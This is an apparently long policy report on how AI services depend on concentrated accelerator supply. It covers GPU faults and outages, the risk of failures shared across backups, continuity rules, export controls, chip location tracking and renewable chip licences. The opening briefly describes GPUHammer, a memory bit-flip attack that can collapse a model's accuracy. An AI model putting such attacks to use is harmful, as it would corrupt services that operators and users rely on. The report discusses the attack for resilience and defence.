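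In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack that changes single bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. One changed bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. The attack worked on the A6000, a workstation GPU with ordinary graphics memory, but not on an A100 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which can slow AI work by up to 10%. If a whole fleet needed a fix like this, it could suddenly lose up to a tenth of its capacity even though every chip still worked.

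Installing a fix also takes capacity away for a while, because servers usually have to restart. If an operator takes a fraction *d* of its servers offline at a time and each batch needs *b* hours, the whole fleet takes

*T* = *b* / *d* hours.

If an operator fixes a security flaw by taking 5% of its servers offline at a time, and each batch takes two hours, the whole job takes 40 hours and users may notice nothing. If attackers were already using the flaw and the operator wanted to finish in eight hours, it would have to take 25% offline at a time. A service that needs 95% of its servers at the busiest hour could then meet only 79% of demand at that hour. No AI company is publicly known to have had to do this.

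A hardware defect could be harder to repair. If a fire hazard, for example, forced owners to switch off all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, a hospital whose AI provider used only those chips would lose its service completely, even though other accelerators would keep running.

The best-documented fault in accelerator software so far produced bad answers but no outage. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company explained that a wrong setting on its TPU servers had made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers in late August and early September 2025. A separate bug in the TPU compiler sometimes made a model miss the most likely next word. Neither fault affected the other chips, so using several kinds of accelerator limited the damage. But Anthropic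 took weeks to diagnose the problems, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms.

### How good is the comparison with CrowdStrike?

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file called for 21 pieces of data, but the software was built for 20. When the software tried to read the missing one from memory it wasn't allowed to access, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had failed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

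During the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, Tully and colleagues (2025, JAMA Network Open) scanned the networks of 2,232 American hospitals from outside and found disrupted services at 759 of them. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were used directly in patient care, such as health record access and fetal monitoring. The scans couldn't confirm that CrowdStrike had caused each disruption, and the company disputed the findings.

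A GPU driver could fail in much the same way. Like CrowdStrike's software, it runs inside the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can stop the whole machine. The main difference is that CrowdStrike sent its file to all customers at once, while data centre operators decide when to install a new Nvidia driver and can try it on a few servers first. They can also usually reinstall a server's software remotely.

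These protections don't always work. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine daily update of the operating system on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted a network program, which deleted the routes connecting the servers to the network. OpenAI reported that errors peaked at about 35% of requests in ChatGPT and 25% of those sent by other companies' software through its API. Full recovery took more than 15 hours. The GPUs were undamaged, but engineers had no quick way to reconnect the servers and had to reinstall many of them. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on those servers. This is the closest AI has come to a CrowdStrike failure, though only one company's servers were affected.

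### What has caused outages so far?

The best statistics come from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the severe incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024.

| Cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% |
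| Configuration | 24.5% |
| Software bugs | 21.5% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% |

The infrastructure figure includes the 17.8% of incidents attributed to hardware and maintenance. That category covers worn-out GPUs and every other broken component, so accelerators caused fewer than 18% of the incidents and possibly far fewer. Some faulty GPUs kept running but returned gibberish, which an automatic check for dead servers would miss. People rather than monitoring software reported 38% of generative AI incidents, compared with 14% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers also took about 70% longer to bring the generative AI incidents under control.

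*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a second study from Microsoft, gives a narrower estimate for hardware. It covers all 156 severe incidents on one platform from April to June 2025. Failures in the software that runs the models caused 60% of them, mostly because requests timed out or servers ran out of memory or computing power. Faulty servers caused about six incidents, or 4%, and the faults may have been in parts other than the accelerator. About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address where customers reach a model. A quarter of the incidents took more than 32 hours to bring under control in April, and more than 49 hours in May.

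Both studies cover a single company, and neither counts how many incidents a safety-critical user would have noticed. But they suggest how a chip shortage could make ordinary outages worse. When a server fails, operators move its work to healthy ones, and Ranganathan and colleagues say that spare GPU capacity limits how well this works. A provider that is using all its GPUs to serve paying customers therefore has less room to recover from a fault, even one unrelated to chips.

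The outages that OpenAI (2026) reported in July 2026 show how varied the causes can be. On 14 July a routing change sent too many users to too few servers for about 40 minutes. On 23 July failed network maintenance at a supplier disrupted ChatGPT and the API for almost seven hours. OpenAI attributed part of that time to the supplier's defences against cyberattacks, which set off a second wave of disruption. On 25 July an incompatible settings update interrupted logins and conversations. On 30 July some conversations needed more computing than was available, and OpenAI restored service in under an hour and a half by adding and moving capacity. Only the last of these outages involved too few working chips in the right place, and the quick recovery means that OpenAI had other chips it could use. Earlier, on 4 March, OpenAI lost capacity for half an hour because a scheduling system ran a large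 batch of delayed tasks at once.

Two large cloud outages in 2025 had similar causes, none involving accelerators, and spread much further. On 20 October, two automated programs at Amazon interfered with each other and erased the address record for a database service in Virginia. Other Amazon services needed that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Customers of Lloyds Bank in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts, and the AI search service Perplexity went down. Google Cloud's outage came in June, two days after OpenAI's long one, and ChannelNews' *Major Tech Outages Hit ChatGPT and Google Cloud Services on Consecutive Days* reports that it affected multiple platforms. Google traced it to a policy with blank fields that spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks customers' requests. The disruption lasted more than seven hours, partly because so many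 copies of that program restarted together in one region that they overloaded the database they needed.

### When several AI services fail together

A hospital that can switch between ChatGPT and Claude is safe from most of these outages, unless both fail together. Both failed on 3 September 2026, along with Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Outages at these services are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

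Claude had errors for about three hours, until 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. ChatGPT's first outage began later and was shorter, from 7:43 to 8:17. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue", and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. No one has confirmed a common cause.

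The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (Bell, 2026) reports that the company apologised to its "compute partners" as well as its own users. Anthropic is one of those partners and rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A customer who used both Claude and Grok as a safeguard might therefore have depended on the same site without knowing it. OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit this pattern, so its outage may have been a coincidence.

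Users who left one service may also have overloaded the next. Suppose a large service has four times the traffic of a smaller rival, and a tenth of its users switch when it fails. The rival's traffic rises by 40%, which few companies could handle while chips are scarce. Claude's users saw "overloaded" errors that morning, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) from the outage tracker IsDown. But Claude's trouble began more than an hour before ChatGPT's, so people leaving ChatGPT can't have started it. They could have made it worse, and Claude's users could have added to the load on ChatGPT.

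A better candidate is the morning of 4 June 2024. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes how ChatGPT went down for nearly three hours, while Claude and Perplexity had shorter outages. The order and length of the outages would fit a rush of users from the largest service to its rivals. But Perplexity also bought some of its models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their outages could explain its own without any rush. None of the companies published traffic figures that would show whether a rush happened.

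### What a shared cause does to a backup

Suppose a hospital has two backups for an AI service, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the hospital needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A common-cause failure, which is one fault that disables both, makes this estimate far too low. If each backup fails with probability *p*, and a fraction *β* of its failures comes from causes that also disable the other, the probability of losing both is

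*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]².

The first term covers shared faults and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is less than 0.000001. Both backups therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two backups both fail | Three backups all fail |
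|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of failures are shared, a third backup of the same kind adds almost no protection. The hospital would do better to reduce what the first two share. Cutting shared failures from 10% to 1% helps about as much as making each backup ten times more reliable.

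Nobody has published a value of *β* for rival AI services. Engineers who design industrial safety systems often use values between about 1% and 10% for duplicated equipment. The three-way outage of September 2026 gives a rough check on whether *β* could be zero for AI services. If each service were down 0.5% of the time, independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, so a half-hour overlap would happen about once in 500 years. But outages cluster in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are changing things. If they all fell within a quarter of the week, a half-hour overlap would happen by chance about once in 30 years. That is still rare enough to suspect some connection, though one event can't give a reliable figure for *β*.

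To choose backups that share little, a user needs to know something about what each service runs on. Two AI companies may use the same data centre, the same cloud company's network or the same version of Nvidia's driver. A backup on Google's TPUs would escape a fault in that driver, but not a fault in a network that both services use. A hospital could also keep a small open model on its own server. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people running open models themselves, and found that most came from the software environment, settings and installation, not from flaws in the models. A local backup is independent of the cloud, but it may have a much larger *p*, especially if nobody has started it since the last update.

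### Advice, action and chips on board

The harm an outage does depends on what the AI was doing. Software that marks a suspected stroke on a brain scan advises a doctor, who can still read the scan if the software fails, but will get to it later. A driverless car acts on its own, so it needs a safe fallback that works as soon as its AI fails.

Systems that must act within a fraction of a second usually carry their own chips. An automated insulin pump calculates doses on a small processor in the device, and many pumps return to a preset rate when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor. Some Ukrainian attack drones use onboard chips to finish their flight when jamming cuts the radio link. A cloud outage can't stop these devices directly, but a faulty update or a chip defect could, and it might affect every device of the same model.

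Many vehicles also rely on remote help for unusual situations. When a power cut darkened much of San Francisco in December 2025, the onboard computers in Waymo's driverless taxis still worked, and the cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops. Sometimes they asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This worked well when one car needed help, but hundreds did, and so many asked at once that the answers came late. Some cars stood in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but it suspended the service.

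Most medical AI still advises staff, so when it is cut off, radiologists read scans in the order they arrive and nurses return to their usual checks and paper forms. Banks use AI to make payment decisions in less than a second, which leaves no time for a person to step in. If a bank's system fails, a card network such as Visa can approve or refuse payments on the bank's behalf under rules agreed in advance, a service called stand-in processing. Since 2020, Visa has offered a version that uses a neural network to imitate the bank's past decisions, which may be a good backup for the bank's system but is also an AI service that can fail.

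Electricity grids have the most developed backup practices. American reliability rules require the companies that run the high-voltage grid to be able to move to backup control within two hours of losing a control centre, and to practise this every year. Most AI in their control rooms forecasts demand, wind and sunshine, and an operator who loses a forecast can use the previous one for some hours. The reliability rules predate today's AI, and they protect against its loss only as long as operators can still run the grid without it.

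Staff may lose that ability sooner than managers expect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were also performing many more colonoscopies by then, so fatigue or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall. If the rest was lost skill, the doctors lost it within a few months.

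A shortage of staff can be a bigger problem than a loss of skill. Suppose a bank's system flags 100,000 suspicious payments a day and AI clears 95% of them, leaving 5,000 for staff. Without the AI, the same staff would face 20 times the work. Even if they judged each payment as well as before, the bank would have to let most flagged payments through unchecked or block customers' money for days. A fallback plan for staff to take over is realistic only if the bank has kept enough staff or has decided in advance which cases can wait.

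### Do continuity rules reach the chips?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, but doesn't require a second supplier or a second kind of chip. High-risk uses include credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients, and safety components of electricity, gas and water supply. A bank's fraud detection isn't on the list, and the Act doesn't cover military systems.

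The article isn't in force yet. The requirements for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same years.

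Finance has stricter rules. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier and to consider whether they depend too heavily on any one. It also lets European regulators supervise "critical" suppliers directly. The regulators' first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Nvidia, TSMC or the specialist AI developers.

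DORA covers more of the hardware supply than that list suggests. Its definition of a technology service includes hardware rental and the technical support a hardware maker provides through software or firmware updates. A bank that runs its own Nvidia servers under a support contract would therefore probably have to treat Nvidia as a supplier. A bank that rents the same GPUs through a cloud company has a contract only with the cloud company. It may have to examine the cloud company's important subcontractors, but a chipmaker that sold the company hardware years ago isn't obviously one of them.

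Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind only companies that the Treasury designates. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury hadn't designated any. A designated cloud company would have to manage risks from its essential suppliers, which could include Nvidia, but the duty would fall on the cloud company.

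The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, has warned most directly about AI hardware. In November 2024 it listed reliance on specialised hardware, cloud services and ready-made models among the ways AI could increase risk to the whole financial system. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of "a few dominant providers for AI hardware and cloud services". FSB (2025) included a case study of generative AI and warned that dependence on a few suppliers creates vulnerabilities where there are few alternatives. It also proposed indicators that regulators could monitor, and found that regulators lacked data and common definitions.

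The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can't compel anyone to act on its findings. A bank could probably satisfy its supervisors by holding contracts with two cloud companies and rehearsing a move from one to the other every year, even if both companies ran its models on the same generation of Nvidia GPUs with the same driver.

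## Does concentrated supply help governments to govern AI?

The concentration that makes AI services fragile also helps governments to control who can build AI. When only one or two companies can do an essential step in chip production, known as a chokepoint, a government with authority over them can deny accelerators to a whole country. The United States has used several chokepoints to limit China's computing power, with partial success. It could probably keep most of that control even if more factories in allied countries shared the work. Some controls now under discussion would also create a new way for AI services to fail.

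### Why chips are easier to control than models

The usual case for governing AI through its chips comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A developer needs data, algorithms and computing power to make a model. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, and a thief can copy a finished model, so a government that bans one is unlikely to find every copy. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them, and inspectors can count them and look up how fast each one runs. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Very few companies make the chips, so a government has few factories to watch.

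A government could use these properties to see who can train a large model, to steer chips towards uses it favours, or to cut off a developer that breaks safety rules. Akimitsu borrows a similar distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, between a state's ability to deny access to a chokepoint under its authority and its ability to gather information from the trade that passes through.

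The argument is weaker for small models. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised models could be dangerous without much computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has proposed a treaty that depends on the narrow supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to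 be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and nearly two years to perform 10^24.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factories onwards, monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and processor dies as well as packaging, so that they could check one count against another. For example, if each accelerator needs eight stacks of HBM, the memory makers ship 800,000 stacks, and the packaging plants report 90,000 finished accelerators, then 720,000 stacks are accounted for. The other 80,000 may be in storage, scrapped, or used in 10,000 accelerators built in secret. A small team could do this calculation every month with three memory makers and one dominant packager, but it would be much harder with dozens of each.

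Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty, because most countries don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections of its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for its chip factories.

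Concentrated production doesn't help governments find chips that suppliers have already sold, which by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million H100s. To find them, the treaty would rely on compulsory registers, intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers. Better algorithms would also undermine the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in four years 16 H100s could train a model that takes about 1,300 today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, which is probably its least popular part. No government has adopted the proposal, and its text says the political will doesn't exist.

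### What have export controls achieved?

American export controls on China are the largest real test of governing AI through chips. They began with advanced accelerators in October 2022. The United States added HBM in December 2024, according to *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024). One rule could reach all three HBM makers, even though Samsung and SK Hynix are Korean, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology.

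A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gave foundries and packaging companies extra checks to carry out on advanced chips (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). The checks are meant to make it harder for a customer to order a restricted AI chip under another description. They are practical only because there are so few foundries and packaging companies.

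The rules on finished chips have since become looser in one respect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. Its conditions also protect American supply. An exporter has to show that sales to China won't take foundry capacity away from American customers, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to the United States.

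In November 2026 the bureau closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries. Overseas data centres now need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the bureau's usual scale, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

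Congress may go further. By early December, it was close to adding three bills to the annual defence act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad |
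| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their rules |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Scott's approval probably raises that chance.

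The controls have coincided with a large gap in computing power. By Epoch AI's count, about 10% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because American companies have spent much more on AI. The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the leading Chinese developer was about six months behind the Americans, and the gap has probably narrowed since. Chinese developers have used older Nvidia chips, rented foreign ones and found more efficient methods, and some have used smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China.

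Chinese accelerators have replaced only part of the missing imports. Huawei supplied about 3% of the computing power shipped worldwide in late 2025, according to Voronoi's chart. If China's share of deliveries was still about 10% then, Huawei provided roughly 30% of the country's supply. The domestic share is probably somewhat higher, because the chart leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, though Faisal reports that it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

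Memory seems harder for China to replace than processors. The Chinese company CXMT sells ordinary DRAM but isn't among the three established HBM suppliers, so a Chinese designer can have working processors and still lack the memory to go with them. If CXMT learned to make advanced HBM in volume, the United States would lose one of its most effective controls.

Sastry and colleagues warned that controls would encourage smuggling and lead countries to build separate supply chains. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022, but they gave Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market for chips that few buyers would have chosen over Nvidia's. The controls have also led China to use its own chokepoints. The day after the HBM rule appeared, China banned exports of gallium to the United States, and it suspended the ban only in November 2025. In July 2026 Beijing called the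 three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's control of gallium gives it some power to disrupt those supply chains itself.

### Should China depend on TSMC too?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks chip controls could make the worst supply failure more likely. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he argues that if AI gave the United States a decisive military advantage and China had no access to it, China's best response would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. He would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and have TSMC make chips they design themselves, so that China would lose its supply too if it attacked. He would still ban sales of chipmaking machines to China, to keep it from becoming self-sufficient.

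Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view. He compared selling H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI matters that much militarily, better chips would strengthen China's armed forces for as long as peace lasted.

Thompson's argument depends on chips having a large influence on a decision about war. A war over Taiwan could cost the world trillions of dollars and would expose China to sanctions and military defeat, so the loss of access to TSMC might add little deterrence. It could matter more in a decision about a blockade or a limited strike, which is a closer call. Dependence on TSMC would also deter China less as Chinese factories improved. China has good reason to keep improving them even if it can buy from TSMC, because the United States could cut it off again at any time.

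### Do more suppliers mean less control?

More suppliers would make AI services safer from fires and earthquakes, but would give regulators more factories to watch and smugglers more places to try. A simple model shows how large each effect might be. Suppose *n* equal suppliers operate in different allied countries. Each year, each has a probability *q* of letting restricted chips through and a probability *p* of a long stoppage. If these events are independent, then

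chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

chance that all production stops = *p*^*n*.

Here are the results if both *p* and *q* are 2%:

| Suppliers | Chance of a leak somewhere | Chance that all production stops | Output lost if one stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 1 in 2,500 | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 1 in 125,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 1 in 300 million | 20% |

Going from one supplier to three roughly triples the chance of a leak but almost eliminates the chance of a complete halt. With three suppliers, a leaking one could divert at most a third of the world's output, so the average number of diverted chips wouldn't rise. In reality, the chance of a complete halt would fall less, because three foundries would probably still share ASML's scanners and other inputs.

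How much this matters depends on the purpose of the control. The United States wants its own developers to have far more computing power than China's, and a few extra leaks would hardly change that lead. The superintelligence treaty is stricter, because a single hidden cluster might break it. Each additional factory would make the treaty harder to enforce, though more inspectors could reduce the difficulty.

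HBM shows that a government can control a product with several makers. Three companies in two countries produce it, and the United States restricted all of them with one rule. To do this, it needed authority over every supplier. Factories in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe could therefore remove TSMC as a single point of failure and still leave allied governments in control. But the factories would have to cover every production step, and Thompson notes that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab still go back to Taiwan for packaging.

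Allied governments would also have to agree, and their interests differ. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government loses more from equipment controls than the American government. In negotiations over the MATCH Act, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing machines in China with a requirement for American permission. Spreading a supply chain over more countries also gives more governments the power to interrupt it, as Nexperia's customers found during a dispute between the Netherlands and China.

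The conflict with continuity is much greater for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start concentrating AI chips in fewer places, perhaps with tax breaks for universities and small companies that move theirs into large data centres. The superintelligence treaty would let inspectors demand further consolidation. Fewer sites are easier to inspect, but a fire or power cut at one would interrupt more services, and a hospital would find it harder to keep a backup elsewhere. The treaty's exemption for groups of up to 16 H100s would help, since a hospital could run a small model on its own server.

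### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would require some way of checking where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements from the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. A location check by signal uses the time a message takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

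100 × *t* kilometres

away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer without stealing its key and answering from another computer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing the research centre CSET. That is usually enough to identify the country, though not the building.

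The method can't locate a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running to reply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using it for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. But people can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group filled a site with non-working copies of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers attached, and one man posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

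Nvidia's position on tracking has changed. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, that a built-in means of disabling chips would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

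Concentrated supply gives Nvidia some of the power that governments want, without the legal limits that apply to a government. On 30 November, a day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. It gave no date for the requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small fraction of the GPUs in use. Nvidia also asks these customers for lists of their own clients before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre is late, according to Faisal.

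Location reports pose little danger to continuity by themselves. If the tracking server failed, the chips would keep working and auditors would lack location data for a while. Reber's warning applies much more to chips that someone can switch off.

### Chips that need a renewable licence

Sastry and colleagues also discuss ways for a regulator to enforce rules through the hardware. In one version, each accelerator would hold a digital licence and would stop or slow down if the regulator didn't renew it before it expired. A smuggled chip would become useless within weeks. The Chip Security Act doesn't require such licences.

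The danger is that all licensed chips would depend on one renewal service. Suppose that a licence lasts *L* days and a chip renews it when *m* days are left. If renewal dates are spread evenly, an outage of *D* days stops a fraction

(*D* − *m*) / (*L* − *m*)

of all chips. The formula applies when *D* is between *m* and *L*. In a shorter outage no chips stop, and in a longer one they all do.

| Length of outage | 1-day licence, renewed at expiry | 30-day licence, renewed at expiry | 30-day licence, renewed 15 days early |
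|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 13% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 day | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 7 days | 100% | 23% | 0% |
| 19 days | 100% | 63% | 27% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Installed accelerators would keep running through a month-long halt in the supply of new chips, but they would all stop if their licences went unrenewed for a month. Buying from several designers wouldn't help if chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google used the same licensing service, because they would all fail together.

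With early renewal, as in the last column, no chip stops during the first 15 days of an outage, but a smuggled chip would keep running for 15 to 30 days after the regulator decided to block it. That delay seems acceptable for most purposes, since training a large model usually takes months.

An attacker who seized the licence service could do more damage than an accidental outage. With the signing keys, the attacker could approve smuggled chips or refuse to renew the licences for all other chips. A government could also misuse the service. A German hospital with licensed chips would depend on the good will of whichever country ran the renewals. The German government might therefore prefer to buy unlicensed chips from Huawei, which could help end the American control that the licences were meant to preserve.

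One safeguard is to divide the power to renew licences among several countries. Sastry and colleagues describe multiparty control, in which several parties must agree before a risky training run can start, and the same idea could apply to licences. Suppose five countries each hold a key and any three can renew. No two countries could stop the world's chips by refusing, and an attacker would have to steal three keys to issue false licences. If each country's service were unavailable 1% of the time, independently, renewals would be unavailable only about 0.001% of the time. If all five had to agree, any one could block renewals, and they would be unavailable about 5% of the time.

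Another option is to limit what an unlicensed chip can do. Sastry and colleagues mention physical limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to communicate constantly, while a small model can run on one or a few. A chip with an expired licence could lose its fast connections but still run a small model that answers a hospital's questions. Services that run very large models across a whole rack would still suffer. Sastry and colleagues also recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly and giving users legal safeguards against misuse of the controls. Nobody has tried such a licence on a large fleet of AI chips.

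### The withdrawal of two Claude models, June 2026

A government has already interrupted a major AI service without restricting the supply of chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government early access to new models, and had explicitly ruled out a licence requirement. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

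Anthropic is an American company and had to obey the order, so the United States didn't need a chip chokepoint to make it comply. Concentrated supply is useful mainly against developers outside a government's legal reach. For companies within it, a legal order is faster and more precise than withholding chips. Such an order can also affect users much sooner than a factory failure would.

Customers who depended on the two models had to switch to an older model or another company's, and some would have had to repeat their safety tests first. A second kind of accelerator would not have helped, because the order applied to the models, not the hardware. A hospital with a rival developer's model already tested and ready could have switched that day. If the order had covered every model above a certain level of ability, the rival's model might have become unavailable too, and the hospital would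 have needed a less capable model or one on its own server.

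## What would reduce the dependence, and what would it cost?

Each remedy protects against only some failures, and they differ greatly in how long they take and who pays. For example, a tested second model would have protected a hospital when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models in June 2026, but it would not replace the missing accelerators if TSMC stopped production.

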